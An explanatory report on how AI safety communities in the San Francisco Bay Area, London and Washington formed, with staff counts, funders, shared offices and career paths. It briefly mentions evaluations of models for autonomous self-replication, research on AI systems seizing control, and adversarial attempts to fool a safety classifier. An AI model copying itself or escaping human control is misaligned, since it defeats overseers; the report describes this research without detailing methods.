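# AI safety communities in the San Francisco Bay Area, London and Washington: what each city offers and what strategy it calls for

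## AI safety work and how it came to these three cities

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Some of these harms come from misuse, such as someone using an AI model to help write malicious software or make a biological weapon. Others are accidents, in which a system pursues something its makers never intended. Many people in the field think an accident with a sufficiently capable system could end in human extinction. The AI safety community consists of the people and organisations whose main work is reducing these severe risks. Researchers who study biased software, privacy or copyright are mostly not part of it, and some of them object to its priorities. In Politico's October 2023 investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley,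 said that a focus on existential dangers would steer lawmakers away from the harms AI already causes.

The AI safety community is concentrated in a few places, above all the San Francisco Bay Area, London and Washington, D.C., and its members do different work in each. This pattern is partly the result of planning and partly luck, which matters to anyone deciding where to work or what to fund. If an organisation chose its city for a reason, they can check whether that reason still holds. But an organisation may be in a city only because its founder lived there when the money arrived, and then its location is weak evidence that the city suits the work.

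### Terms

Technical safety research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended and how to measure whether they do. Researchers do much of this measuring with evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, ARC Evals, a non-profit now called METR, worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models for "autonomous replication and adaptation" before release, according to the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), a British government team. The term refers, roughly, to a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running without human help.

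AI governance work is research, advice and advocacy on the laws, rules and institutions that apply to advanced AI. The Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford, lists Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe's 2021 study of the Baruch Plan among its key papers on the subject. The plan was a failed American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control.

Advocacy means trying to persuade lawmakers, officials or the public directly, rather than publishing research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley does a good deal of it. It wants all AI development to stop until someone has worked out how to give AI systems safe goals. Two of its leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, made that case to a general audience in their September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One person may do both research and advocacy. Politico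 found that Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the think tank RAND, had drafted a proposal for licensing advanced AI in 2023 and, by his own account, had shared it with about 40 congressional staff.

Field-building is recruiting, training, housing and connecting people so that more of them can do safety work. Between 2013 and 2018, for instance, MIRI paid for groups of researchers around the world to run their own workshops.

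Frontier labs, such as Google DeepMind in London and OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco, are companies that train the most capable AI models.

A hub is a city with enough AI safety organisations, people and shared workspace that newcomers move there for it. Berkeley is the standard example. In 2022 ES and Vaidehi, two members of the local effective altruism community (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time), wrote a guide for new arrivals. They described summer programmes that drew people from all over and two shared offices near the university campus, one of which hosted staff from about ten organisations. They also warned that the offices were selective and that applicants might never learn the criteria.

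ES and Vaidehi explain that when people in the field say "the Bay", they usually mean San Francisco or Berkeley, a university town 45 minutes away. In this report, "Berkeley" and "the Bay Area" both refer to San Francisco, Berkeley and Stanford University to the south. "London" includes Oxford and Cambridge, each about an hour away by train. "Washington" means the whole capital region, including the agencies and think tanks in the Virginia and Maryland suburbs.

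### The Bay Area

Yudkowsky founded MIRI, the oldest of the Bay Area organisations, with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. It was then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and its aim was to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Over the next three years Yudkowsky concluded that matching such a machine's goals to human values would be a problem in its own right, now called alignment, and the institute turned most of its research to this problem. The institute moved to Silicon Valley in February 2005. In a notice from the time, reproduced in the Alignment Forum's *The SF Bay Area*, it said the move should keep it in better contact with donors and help it find team members and collaborators. This explanation carries some weight because the institute gave it before anyone could know how the move would turn out.

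It is less clear why the community then settled in Berkeley rather than elsewhere in the region. Around the end of 2010, the institute's house for visiting fellows was moving there from Santa Clara. In *Where in the world is the SIAI house*, a thread on the discussion site LessWrong, a would-be visitor asked for the new address after failing to find it.

GiveWell left a much fuller record of its decision, which had nothing to do with AI. GiveWell looks for charities that achieve a great deal per dollar, at that time mostly in global health. It decided in 2012 to leave New York, and by February 2013 it had moved to San Francisco and was sharing an office with Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna (GiveWell, 2013). The first reason was to work more closely with Good Ventures. The second was a hypothesis, set out in GiveWell's *Self-evaluation*,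 that Silicon Valley was a more promising place to find donors. Many of the rich New Yorkers GiveWell had met sat on several charity boards and had largely settled their priorities. Its most prominent contacts in Silicon Valley, unlike those in finance, knew many other major donors and could make introductions. GiveWell acknowledged arguments against the move but reasoned that it would gain a lot if the hypothesis was right and lose little if it was wrong, since staff could keep up their East Coast relationships by visiting.

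A branch of GiveWell called GiveWell Labs became Open Philanthropy and later Coefficient Giving (editor's note on Karnofsky, 2012, *Recent Board Meeting on GiveWell's Evolution*), and it grew into a leading funder of AI safety. GiveWell chose San Francisco for the sake of global health donations, but the choice also put one of AI safety's main sources of money there.

The labs came later. OpenAI was founded in 2015, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Both had financial or personal ties to the funders nearby. According to Politico, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Anthropic's chief executive had once shared a home with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who went on to run Open Philanthropy. These ties don't show that the safety organisations drew the labs to the region. ES and Vaidehi mention both companies'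 San Francisco offices but don't explain the choice of location. The obvious guess is that the supply of engineers and investors attracted them.

In their guide, ES and Vaidehi attributed the Bay Area's importance to founders' effects, meaning that the movement's early organisations happened to start there. A commenter replied that only one of the organisations they named, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), had begun there. GiveWell came from New York, LessWrong was a remote collaboration, and MIRI, the commenter thought, came from Georgia. Since GiveWell and MIRI had moved to be near their funders, the commenter proposed "funders' effects" instead, and the guide now includes both terms. Another comment gave Google, Meta, Stanford and the University of California as reasons to put safety organisations in the Bay Area even if one were starting from scratch.

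By about 2016 the hub's size was itself attracting people, and members of the community had begun to argue about whether that was healthy. One writer quoted on the Alignment Forum called moving to the Bay one of the best things a person could do about existential risk, while others quoted there described newcomers as lonely and competing for the attention of a few well-connected people. CFAR reported in 2017 that having moved to the Bay Area because of its workshops was among the strongest predictors of a participant's "increase in expected impact". This is weak evidence for moving, since people who move after a workshop are likely to be the most committed ones anyway. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, completed its move to the Bay Area in 2017 but left for the United Kingdom in 2019.

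### London, Oxford and Cambridge

The British community has three separate roots that only later grew together. One is commercial. Demis Hassabis and his co-founders started DeepMind in London in 2010 and kept it there after Google bought it in 2014. Ahmed (2026), in *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower*, reports Hassabis's reasons: Britain had talent that American companies were overlooking, DeepMind could expect to have the field to itself for four or five years, and the people who build such a technology should not all come from "20 square miles of the U.S." Another founder, Mustafa Suleyman, had said much the same to a conference audience years before, and Business Insider's *DeepMind cofounder* reports that he credits part of the company's success to being "somewhat removed" from the Valley's way of doing things. The choice was clearly deliberate, but both accounts are recollections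 by successful founders, and hindsight may have made their reasoning seem neater than it was.

Chance played a larger part in the field's academic origins. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was already a postdoctoral fellow at Oxford when he learned that James Martin, a technology entrepreneur, planned to fund research on the future there. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* recounts, as lore, that the university seated Bostrom next to Martin at a donors' dinner. Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, and a small part of it started the Future of Humanity Institute by paying for a few researchers for three years. The institute lasted nineteen years. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea of dangerous AI to a wide public, and the Centre for the Governance of AI began as part of the institute. If Bostrom had held his fellowship elsewhere, this work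 would probably have started at a different university.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge had an even more accidental beginning. By its own account (CSER, 2021), it began with a conversation about global catastrophes between the philosopher Huw Price and the investor Jaan Tallinn, in a cab in Copenhagen in 2011. They founded the centre with the astronomer Martin Rees, who had long pressed Cambridge to take up large policy questions. Tallinn later recalled that each founder wanted something different, and that one wanted a centre with strong links to the British government.

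Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024. According to the institute's closing statement, the Faculty of Philosophy froze its fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The reasons are disputed. Staff blamed bureaucracy. Ough reports that it once took 308 emails to get a small grant into the institute's account, and that staff named this amount of administrative effort "the Oxford". But a former colleague, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". In January 2023 Bostrom also apologised for a racist email he had sent in 1996. The university suspended him while it investigated, and later accepted the apology as sincere. Bostrom told Ough that the university had denied any link between the email and the closure, and had said it lacked the capacity to manage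 the institute. The university's public statement mentions only a regular review of its research structures. The institute does not seem to have closed for lack of donors, since university rules kept it from taking up at least one grant it was offered. Some of its researchers moved elsewhere in Oxford, and others went to AI companies, government and new non-profits.

The third source of London's AI safety community is the government. In April 2023 it announced a £100 million taskforce on AI models, Computer Weekly reported. Ministers modelled it on the pandemic's Vaccine Taskforce, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. It was meant to build a team inside government that could evaluate the most capable models, because without a neutral tester there was a risk of "AI companies marking their own homework". When its chair,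 Ian Hogarth, arrived in June, the responsible department employed one researcher with frontier AI experience, a doctoral student who had paused his studies. Eleven weeks later the Frontier AI Taskforce counted more than 50 years of such experience among its staff, up from three. Years of experience are a crude measure, but the team's expertise did grow. Recruits came from DeepMind and from two Berkeley organisations, Redwood Research and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. An Oxford professor became research director, and a Cambridge professor helped to plan the research.

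The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute later that year and is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the government. AISI's *Third progress report* describes further senior recruits from DeepMind and Oxford. DeepMind and the universities made the institute much easier to staff, though they had not set out to do so.

### Washington

Washington's community is the youngest of the three and the most deliberately built. Its first large institution was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University that opened in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy explained its reasoning in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It expected more frequent demands for government action on AI, and it thought that national security officials cared too much about technological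 superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents. It thought good advice over many years might correct that. It also listed risks, including that the centre could do harm by drawing officials into regulating AI too early.

The choice of university followed from the same plan. Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* attributes the university's selection over several other leading universities to its "pivotal role in the DC policy community". A university's press release is bound to flatter it, but CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, a former head of the intelligence agencies' research organisation, also cited Georgetown's tradition of public service and its many graduates in policy jobs. CSET reported that by 2021 its funding for the years to 2025 had passed $100 million. Open Philanthropy also paid for work on AI at established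 think tanks such as RAND and the Center for a New American Security.

Fellowships came next. These are paid, fixed-term placements or research programmes meant to start a career in the field. In 2021 Open Philanthropy invited people with knowledge of AI or biotechnology to apply for placements of six or twelve months in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It offered fellows training, pay and help finding a host, and required them to live in Washington during the placement. The first group cost Open Philanthropy $2,869,940. The consultants who ran the programme then set up a separate organisation, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which has placed fellows ever since.

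Politico's investigation treated all this as a network of influence, and quoted critics who said that a funder with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic had a conflict of interest in paying people who help to write AI law. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered that the programme pursued no particular policy and did not select fellows for their views on long-term risk. Both sides agreed that Congress and the agencies had too few staff who understood the technology, and neither disputed where the money had come from. The three communities are hard to describe as independent, because a funder in San Francisco built much of the one in Washington and was also the largest donor to Bostrom's institute in Oxford.

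### The question

There are four main positions on whether the three communities should do different things, and why. One favours the Bay Area because safety researchers can work beside the AI companies there. Another favours London because they can work beside a state testing institute. A third favours Washington because federal policy is made there, and the fourth favours building up more cities. Their supporters disagree about whether closeness to AI companies helps safety research or biases it, whether access to government changes policy, and which places can supply and admit the people the work needs.

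## People, organisations and money in each city

In the most detailed public count of people in AI safety, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese (2025) estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) were doing technical safety research in September 2025. An FTE is one person's full-time work, or part-time work that adds up to it. He put non-technical work, mostly governance and advocacy, at another 500. His 2022 estimates were 300 and 100. The count does not record where people work, but its tables list employers individually, so each can be matched to a city.

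### How McAleese counted

McAleese searched for organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, then visited each organisation's website and estimated how many staff it had. MATS, a Berkeley programme that trains safety researchers, also gave him data. Many of the non-technical organisations also work on other subjects, so he guessed what fraction of their staff worked on AI safety. His technical table adds up to 629 full-time equivalent staff, 604 of them at groups that were still active. His non-technical table adds up to 489, although he gives the total as 500 in the text of the post.

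Growth was slow until about 2020. The curve that best fits his technical figures since 2010 rises 21% a year. His 2022 model predicted 484 active technical FTEs for 2025, but the field was a quarter larger than that.

A commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley argued that McAleese had measured employment at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. This leaves out academics who do the same research under another name, as well as many Chinese groups. It also undercounts some listed organisations. The commenter estimated that CHAI had 18 technical FTEs, while McAleese had counted 10. McAleese accepted that he was using employment at safety organisations as a proxy for the size of the field.

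By contrast, a commenter from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge thought McAleese's figure of 25 FTEs for the centre was too high, because it also studies ethics and the humanities and perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the risks of very advanced AI. Someone else asked why Good Ancestors, Pour Demain and the Centre for Future Generations were missing, and McAleese replied that he had never come across them. These three work mainly in Australia, Switzerland and Brussels, which suggests that his list is least complete outside the established hubs. His overall count is probably too low.

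### The count by city

The table below groups McAleese's active organisations by headquarters city, using locations that do not come from him. As elsewhere in this report, "London" includes Oxford and Cambridge. The figures leave out the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI's old research team and a group at New York University, which he marks as closed and which total 25 FTEs. Organisations that work remotely, or whose base is unclear, are in a separate row.

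| Place | Technical FTEs | Non-technical FTEs | Total | Largest entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bay Area | 283 | 65 | 348 | Anthropic (40), METR (31), Goodfire (29) |
| London | 141 | 146 | 287 | AISI (75), Google DeepMind (40), Centre for the Governance of AI (40) |
| Washington | 3 | 30 | 33 | CSET (20), CAISI (10) |
| Other cities | 96 | 139 | 235 | European AI Office, Brussels (50) |
| Remote or unclear | 81 | 109 | 190 | Apart Research (30), Epoch AI (25) |
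| Total | 604 | 489 | 1,093 | |

The Washington row is short. CSET has 20 FTEs, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's counterpart to Britain's AISI, has 10. The only technical entry is Shi Feng's research group at George Washington University, which has three.

On a rough count, most technical safety researchers in the Bay Area work outside the frontier AI companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta employ 60 of the 283. University groups at Berkeley and Stanford have 44, and start-ups such as Goodfire, which sells tools for examining the inner workings of AI models, have about 50. The remaining 129 or so work at non-profits and other small research groups, including METR, Redwood Research and MATS.

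London has half as many technical FTEs as the Bay Area and more than twice as many non-technical ones. AISI, the government's institute, is by far its largest employer, with about a quarter of the total. Nearly two-fifths of all FTEs are outside the three cities. Four university groups in and around Boston have 32 technical FTEs between them, about ten times Washington's total.

### What the errors change

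The first version of the post listed Apart Research, a remote research group, twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in another. McAleese has since replaced these with a single row of 30, but the total under his table is still 645, which no longer matches the rows. Because Apart has no home city, the mistake doesn't affect the comparison between cities.

The figures for the labs matter more, and McAleese had to guess how many lab employees work on safety. His non-technical table also has no entry for Anthropic. Sorting by headquarters puts all of Google DeepMind's safety staff in London, although some work in California. McAleese lists David Krueger's group of 15 at Cambridge, but Krueger has taken a post in Montreal. According to its annual report, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began in Oxford, was trying out co-working and events in a new London office by 2025 and planned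 "a larger on-the-ground presence in DC" for 2026. This report counts Oxford and London as one place, so only the Washington plan would change the table.

The table badly undercounts Washington. It omits the Horizon Institute for Public Service, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (a think tank), and RAND, where dozens of people have worked on AI policy. Even if McAleese had listed RAND, sorting by headquarters would have put it in Santa Monica, California, although much of its policy work happens in its Washington-area office. The table also omits Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had 34 employees in spring 2026, enough to double Washington's total.

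The table shows a clear Bay Area lead in technical research, since London's count would have to double to match it. London's lead in non-technical work is less certain. If the Leverhulme Centre's figure is cut to a quarter and the Bay Area is credited with all of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and has staff in many places, the gap shrinks from 81 FTEs to about 42. Counting Anthropic's policy staff would narrow it further. For Washington, the table shows only that there is little technical research. It doesn't measure the size of the city's policy community.

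### The MATS census

In spring 2026, MATS paid a contractor to do a more thorough count by finding every organisation working on AI safety and establishing or estimating its headcount and annual spending. The contractor relied almost entirely on public information. MATS owns the data and intended to publish the findings in a formal report later that year. So far, only some of the contractor's impressions are public, without totals or a breakdown by city.

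The contractor's difficulties would affect anyone's count. The same people appeared at several organisations, often because a funder had become an adviser to the groups it supported, so a simple tally would count them more than once. Contractors were also easy to miss. The person compiling the census worked in the field for weeks without being included in anyone's figures. Some new organisations had a website announcing them but showed no sign of activity afterwards. Others were active but worked on AI only part of the time. One scholarship programme for young researchers put an estimated 10 to 25% of its effort into AI risk.

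This last problem is likely to grow as more large institutions take up AI safety alongside their other work, and it is worst in Washington. A think tank there with a hundred employees may have five who work on advanced AI and twenty more who do so only when Congress takes up a bill on it. Headcount is a much better guide to how many people work on safety in Berkeley, where many organisations do only safety research.

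McAleese's figures are also out of date, and they predate a large increase in the field's funding. Timaeus, a research group he listed with eight FTEs, has since merged into a new organisation called Resolution, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* (2026). His table lists Redwood Research with ten FTEs. In 2026 Redwood's main funder promised it more than $70 million over two years, or about $3.5 million a year for each of those ten. Part of that will buy computing power, but Redwood will clearly grow beyond ten FTEs.

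### Who pays

The best overview of that money is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November 2026. Manifund is a website where people propose projects and donors fund them in public. Its bulletin lists thirteen funders, itself included. Their giving to AI safety adds up to about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. Both totals are rough, since some money passes through two funders and appears twice, and several of the 2026 figures are targets or estimates. These are the seven that expect to give the most in 2026:

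| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | San Francisco |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | San Francisco |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | London |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Switzerland |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | Britain and Sweden |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | no office |
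| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Berkeley |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, dominates the list. Its own figures cover a slightly different set of grants but show the same growth. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety grantmaking reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and field-building, and expects more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, as much as in all of 2025. It says it is hurrying mainly because very powerful AI may arrive within a few years and because many new donors may be coming, and it wants organisations to be large enough by then to use the money well.

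The other funders are less independent of Coefficient Giving than the table suggests. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports over $200 million from other donors across all its causes, and Manifund puts the total at more than $1 billion. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used to distribute the investor Jaan Tallinn's money, but Moskovitz supplied $29 million of the $63 million it recommended in its main round of 2026. He also tentatively promised about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new scheme in which a panel of evaluators advises several donors at once.

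Funders in San Francisco and Berkeley account for about 70% of the expected 2026 total. No funder on Manifund's list has its main base in Washington, although Coefficient Giving recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work there. This concentration may give people in the Bay Area an advantage. Coefficient Giving usually finds grantees through its own research rather than through applications, and says staff time is its main constraint, so it presumably helps an organisation if the grantmakers already know its founders. But the bulletin has no data on whether nearby applicants do better, and some funders deliberately look elsewhere. Astralis, for example, concentrates on Europe and Asia, and takes no money from major AI companies or their employees.

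BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026, a sign that the city is attracting organisations in the field. It is building a campus there for more than 200 people. It also began making grants on a large scale that year.

### Where the money goes

How much of this money each city receives is unknown. Manifund's bulletin doesn't break funding down by place. Manifund's database, Trace, covered $3.5 billion in AI safety funding by November 2026. *Announcing Trace* describes searches by organisation and by funder and a breakdown by cause, but no search or breakdown by city. Anyone can download the grant data and could add the locations, as with McAleese's table.

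Money often changes cities more than once, so a simple tally by city could count it twice. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists the backers of one Berkeley research group in 2025, including Coefficient Giving and CSET, which was itself created with Open Philanthropy's money. A dollar could therefore go from San Francisco to CSET at Georgetown and then to Berkeley, and the tally would credit it to both Washington and the Bay Area.

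A few very large grants would also decide the outcome of a comparison of funding by city. The largest AI safety grant Coefficient Giving has ever made is $160 million for Resolution, led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving, and the announcement doesn't mention a city. Epoch AI is to receive $68 million over three years. Assigning these two organisations to different cities would move more than $200 million between the totals.

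Some individual sums are known for London. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants, of £563,600 and £640,000, to the London Initiative for Safe AI, which runs a shared workspace for researchers. According to Manifund, the chip maker Nvidia promised in October 2026 to provide computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. London also has far more government money than either American city, which totals of private funding don't include.

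### Money from AI company shares

The AI companies' shareholders may give far more than any amount in Manifund's table. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has started to give away some of its wealth. Its AI resilience programme covers AI safety, biological and cyber threats, and AI's effect on young people. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants under this programme. By 1 November it had not published a list of recipients, and safety researchers had no way to apply. Manifund's figure of $250 million for the year is an estimate based on these statements. The programme had three publicly named staff, and all fifteen of the foundation's open jobs were in San Francisco.

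Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources of donations. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Employees have pledged shares worth an estimated $23 billion, and the company matches these pledges, with up to three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff. The fund and the matched pledges together came to about $144 billion at the 23 November price. The seven founders have also promised to give away 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the initial offering price. Anthropic's filing calls these promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

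Nobody has promised AI safety even one per cent of the $144 billion, which would be $1.4 billion, more than three-quarters of what all of Manifund's funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) lists large donations to traditional non-profits and direct payments to particular groups of people as examples of what the fund might do, and it discusses job losses at more length than any other problem. The employees' giving is harder to predict. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) describes charities for causes from global health to animal welfare competing for their attention, and reports that at least one founder will give to a federal savings programme for children.

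The money will also take time to arrive. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November 2027 for most of theirs. The fund has no timetable for its donations. Employees who put shares into donor-advised funds, which are accounts reserved for later charitable giving, have no deadline for passing the money on. An organisation that signs a long lease in 2026 relying on these pledges is taking a considerable risk.

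If the money does reach AI safety, the Bay Area seems best placed to receive it, because Anthropic has its headquarters there and many of the new donors will know local researchers personally. But local donations may go to other causes. Anthropic has promised $50 million to Bay Area non-profits through 2027, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank, a winter shelter, a toy programme and a charity for the poor.

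In Washington, by contrast, groups that lobby Congress will need other funding, because Anthropic has ruled out using the shares in its Public Benefit Fund for lobbying or political giving. The fund could still pay for research at a think tank. Lobbying groups might instead get money from Anthropic's separate spending on policy, which in 2026 included $40 million for Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

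## The case for the Bay Area: working beside the AI companies

People who favour the Bay Area think safety researchers should work where companies build the most capable AI. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, Anthropic's in the SoMa district (Morgan, 2026, *Inside the AI resistance*). A researcher who lives nearby can talk to the companies' staff about unpublished work and find out which safety measures a company would adopt. If a project fails, the researcher can join another group without moving house. Founders meet collaborators at parties and can find desks, advisers and early staff for a new organisation within weeks. Each newcomer makes this a little easier for the next. Economists call this effect agglomeration, and it is why supporters expect one large hub to do better than several small ones.

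Most of the community's shared offices are in Berkeley, across the bay from San Francisco, which puts some distance between the community and the companies. Austin, who runs the funding site Manifund, wrote in *Fundraising for Mox coworking and events in SF* (2025) that he used to wonder why the offices were there while stuck in traffic on the bridge. A commenter on his post agreed that people cross the bay less often than one might expect.

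### The shared offices

Constellation, a non-profit research centre in downtown Berkeley, is the busiest of the offices. It fills five floors and hosts between 200 and 400 people a day from non-profits, universities, companies and government, according to its job advert for a *Facilities Coordinator / Facilities Specialist*. The upper figure exceeds McAleese's count of 348 full-time equivalents for the entire Bay Area. Some of those 400 must be visitors or support staff, but the comparison is another sign that his count is low.

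Constellation's most direct link to the AI companies is through training. Its staff list includes a team that supports the Anthropic Fellows Program and the OpenAI Fellowship as well as Constellation's own Astra Fellowship. It also runs weekly seminars and helps founders start new organisations. In Constellation's *Network & Research*, Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, calls conversations there "an essential part" of how he formed his views on which risks to study, though he doesn't say whether he had already joined Anthropic at the time. Constellation adds that some papers exist only because their authors met in the building, but it doesn't identify which of the four papers it features began that way. Marks's comment is more specific, but Constellation chose to publish both claims, and it has an incentive to tell such stories because it needs members and donors.

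FAR Labs, also in downtown Berkeley, is smaller. The research non-profit FAR.AI opened it in March 2023, and it soon had about 30 members, most of them from four organisations, according to *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space*. A later job advert, FAR.AI's *Co-working Space Manager*, puts the number above 40.

Lighthaven is a campus of about 30,000 square feet for conferences and courses. Lightcone Infrastructure runs it, along with the discussion site LessWrong. In *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, Lightcone reports spending about $500,000 of the previous year's donations on Lighthaven, which hosted more than 35 programmes and large events. Many of the visitors are rationalists, members of a movement that grew up around LessWrong and who try to reason more accurately, often about AI. Lightcone also built the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book and lends the campus to readers of the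 popular rationalist blog Astral Codex Ten for meetups, according to the blog's *Open Thread 413*. A newcomer may therefore meet the same people at a research workshop and at a party.

Mox is the one large shared office in San Francisco itself. It began when Austin put his question about the bridge to leaders at Constellation, Lighthaven, FAR Labs and Open Philanthropy. None of them had a good answer, and they all thought a San Francisco hub made sense but hoped somebody else would build it, so Austin built one with $300,000 from Manifund. It opened in February 2025, and six weeks later it had more than 40 members and had hosted 20 events.

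After a year, Mox had 183 members and four floors, and 50 to 80 people worked there on a typical day. It had hosted 377 events, including two that few cities could have filled at short notice. At one, Anthropic research scholars presented a paper on misaligned AI before publishing it. At the other, METR and a software company ran a randomised trial with 300 programmers to see whether AI agents made them more productive.

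Mox's history mostly supports the claim that new projects start quickly in the Bay Area. Several well-connected people had wanted a San Francisco hub, but the dense network there did not produce one until one person took it on. Mox also raised only $550,000 for its first year, after hoping for at least $1.6 million. By early 2026 it was spending about $130,000 a month and earning about $100,000, though a spring appeal raised the $450,000 it needed to continue.

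Austin had listed his doubts before opening. Shared offices are poor businesses, several in the community had already failed, and working side by side might encourage groupthink. He also suspected that most of the interesting work in San Francisco might happen inside the labs, where a shared office would make little difference. This last doubt matters most for anyone who moves to the Bay Area to be near the companies, because living near a lab does not give a researcher access to it.

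### Chance meetings and changes of job

*Location Discussion Takeaways* (2020), by a MIRI employee writing as mingyuan, is the fullest statement of the argument from chance meetings. It gives several reasons why a community should live in one place. According to mingyuan, talking face to face helps people exchange ideas and found organisations, and living close together makes it easier to change jobs. Mingyuan and Oliver Habryka, who now runs Lightcone, had each worked at four organisations in the rationalist and effective altruist movements, which mingyuan thought possible only because so many members lived in the area.

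Careers since then fit the pattern. Nate Thomas co-founded the safety group Redwood Research and led it for two years before running Constellation, according to Redwood Research's *Nate Thomas*. Nicole Ross, Constellation's interim chief executive in 2026, had worked at GiveWell and Coefficient Giving. Beth Barnes worked with DeepMind's chief scientist and then at OpenAI before founding METR, according to METR's *Beth Barnes*. But people also move between cities for work. Constellation's staff include a former employee of Britain's AISI and the former director of a research centre in Cambridge. A big hub probably makes it easier to move between organisations, but the field is small enough that people hear about jobs abroad too.

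mingyuan gave one example of the value of chance meetings, and admitted it was the only one they felt confident telling. Habryka had said he would probably never have relaunched LessWrong, then in decline, if he had not socially known Vaniver, another member. Both had moved to the Bay Area because MIRI and CFAR were there.

Vaniver's reply in the comments suggests that occasional visits also contributed to the relaunch, the community's favourite example. He had laid the groundwork while living in Texas, and had met the people he needed at reunions and winter festivals he flew to. Habryka became more certain about joining at a New Year's party, soon after Vaniver had moved to the Bay Area, and living in the same city made it easy to meet everyone else involved. But Vaniver was unsure whether video calls would have worked just as well, since their meetings with Yudkowsky, for instance, had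 mostly been scheduled.

### Redwood Research

Redwood Research shows in more detail what a new group gained from its neighbours. It works mainly on reducing the risk that AI systems seize control from people. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, two of its leaders, Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, recount how Shlegeris and a few others dropped an earlier project in mid-2021 to run AI safety experiments. Redwood wrote on an effective altruism forum that by October it had ten staff in Berkeley. Its board consisted of Thomas, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI. Few research groups that new have a major funder and a leading expert on the board.

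For its first project, Redwood trained a classifier, a program that sorts text, to stop a language model from continuing a story in a way that injured someone. Contractors then searched for passages that would fool it. AI companies later used similar methods to stop chatbots from giving dangerous answers. When Shlegeris asked Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, whether Redwood's paper had helped with the company's own classifiers, Perez said it had not had much influence, though this seems like the sort of work that being near the companies should help to spread.

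Anthropic had started only recently and was competing with Redwood for recruits, so Shlegeris felt he had to make Redwood look strong. The first version of the paper overstated the results. After criticism, most usefully from Karnofsky, the team published a more cautious account. Shlegeris now regrets trying to compete that way and thinks Redwood should have relied on a reputation for accuracy.

Redwood had more success with a bootcamp. In December 2021 about 40 people came to Berkeley for three weeks of training in machine learning. Shlegeris modelled it on a programming course he had taken at 19, where the students slept on the office floor and helped each other when they got stuck. Barnes took part. Greenblatt came to write teaching materials and stayed to become one of Redwood's main researchers. Shlegeris thinks perhaps most of the participants now work on AI safety, although he accepts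 that many would have done so anyway.

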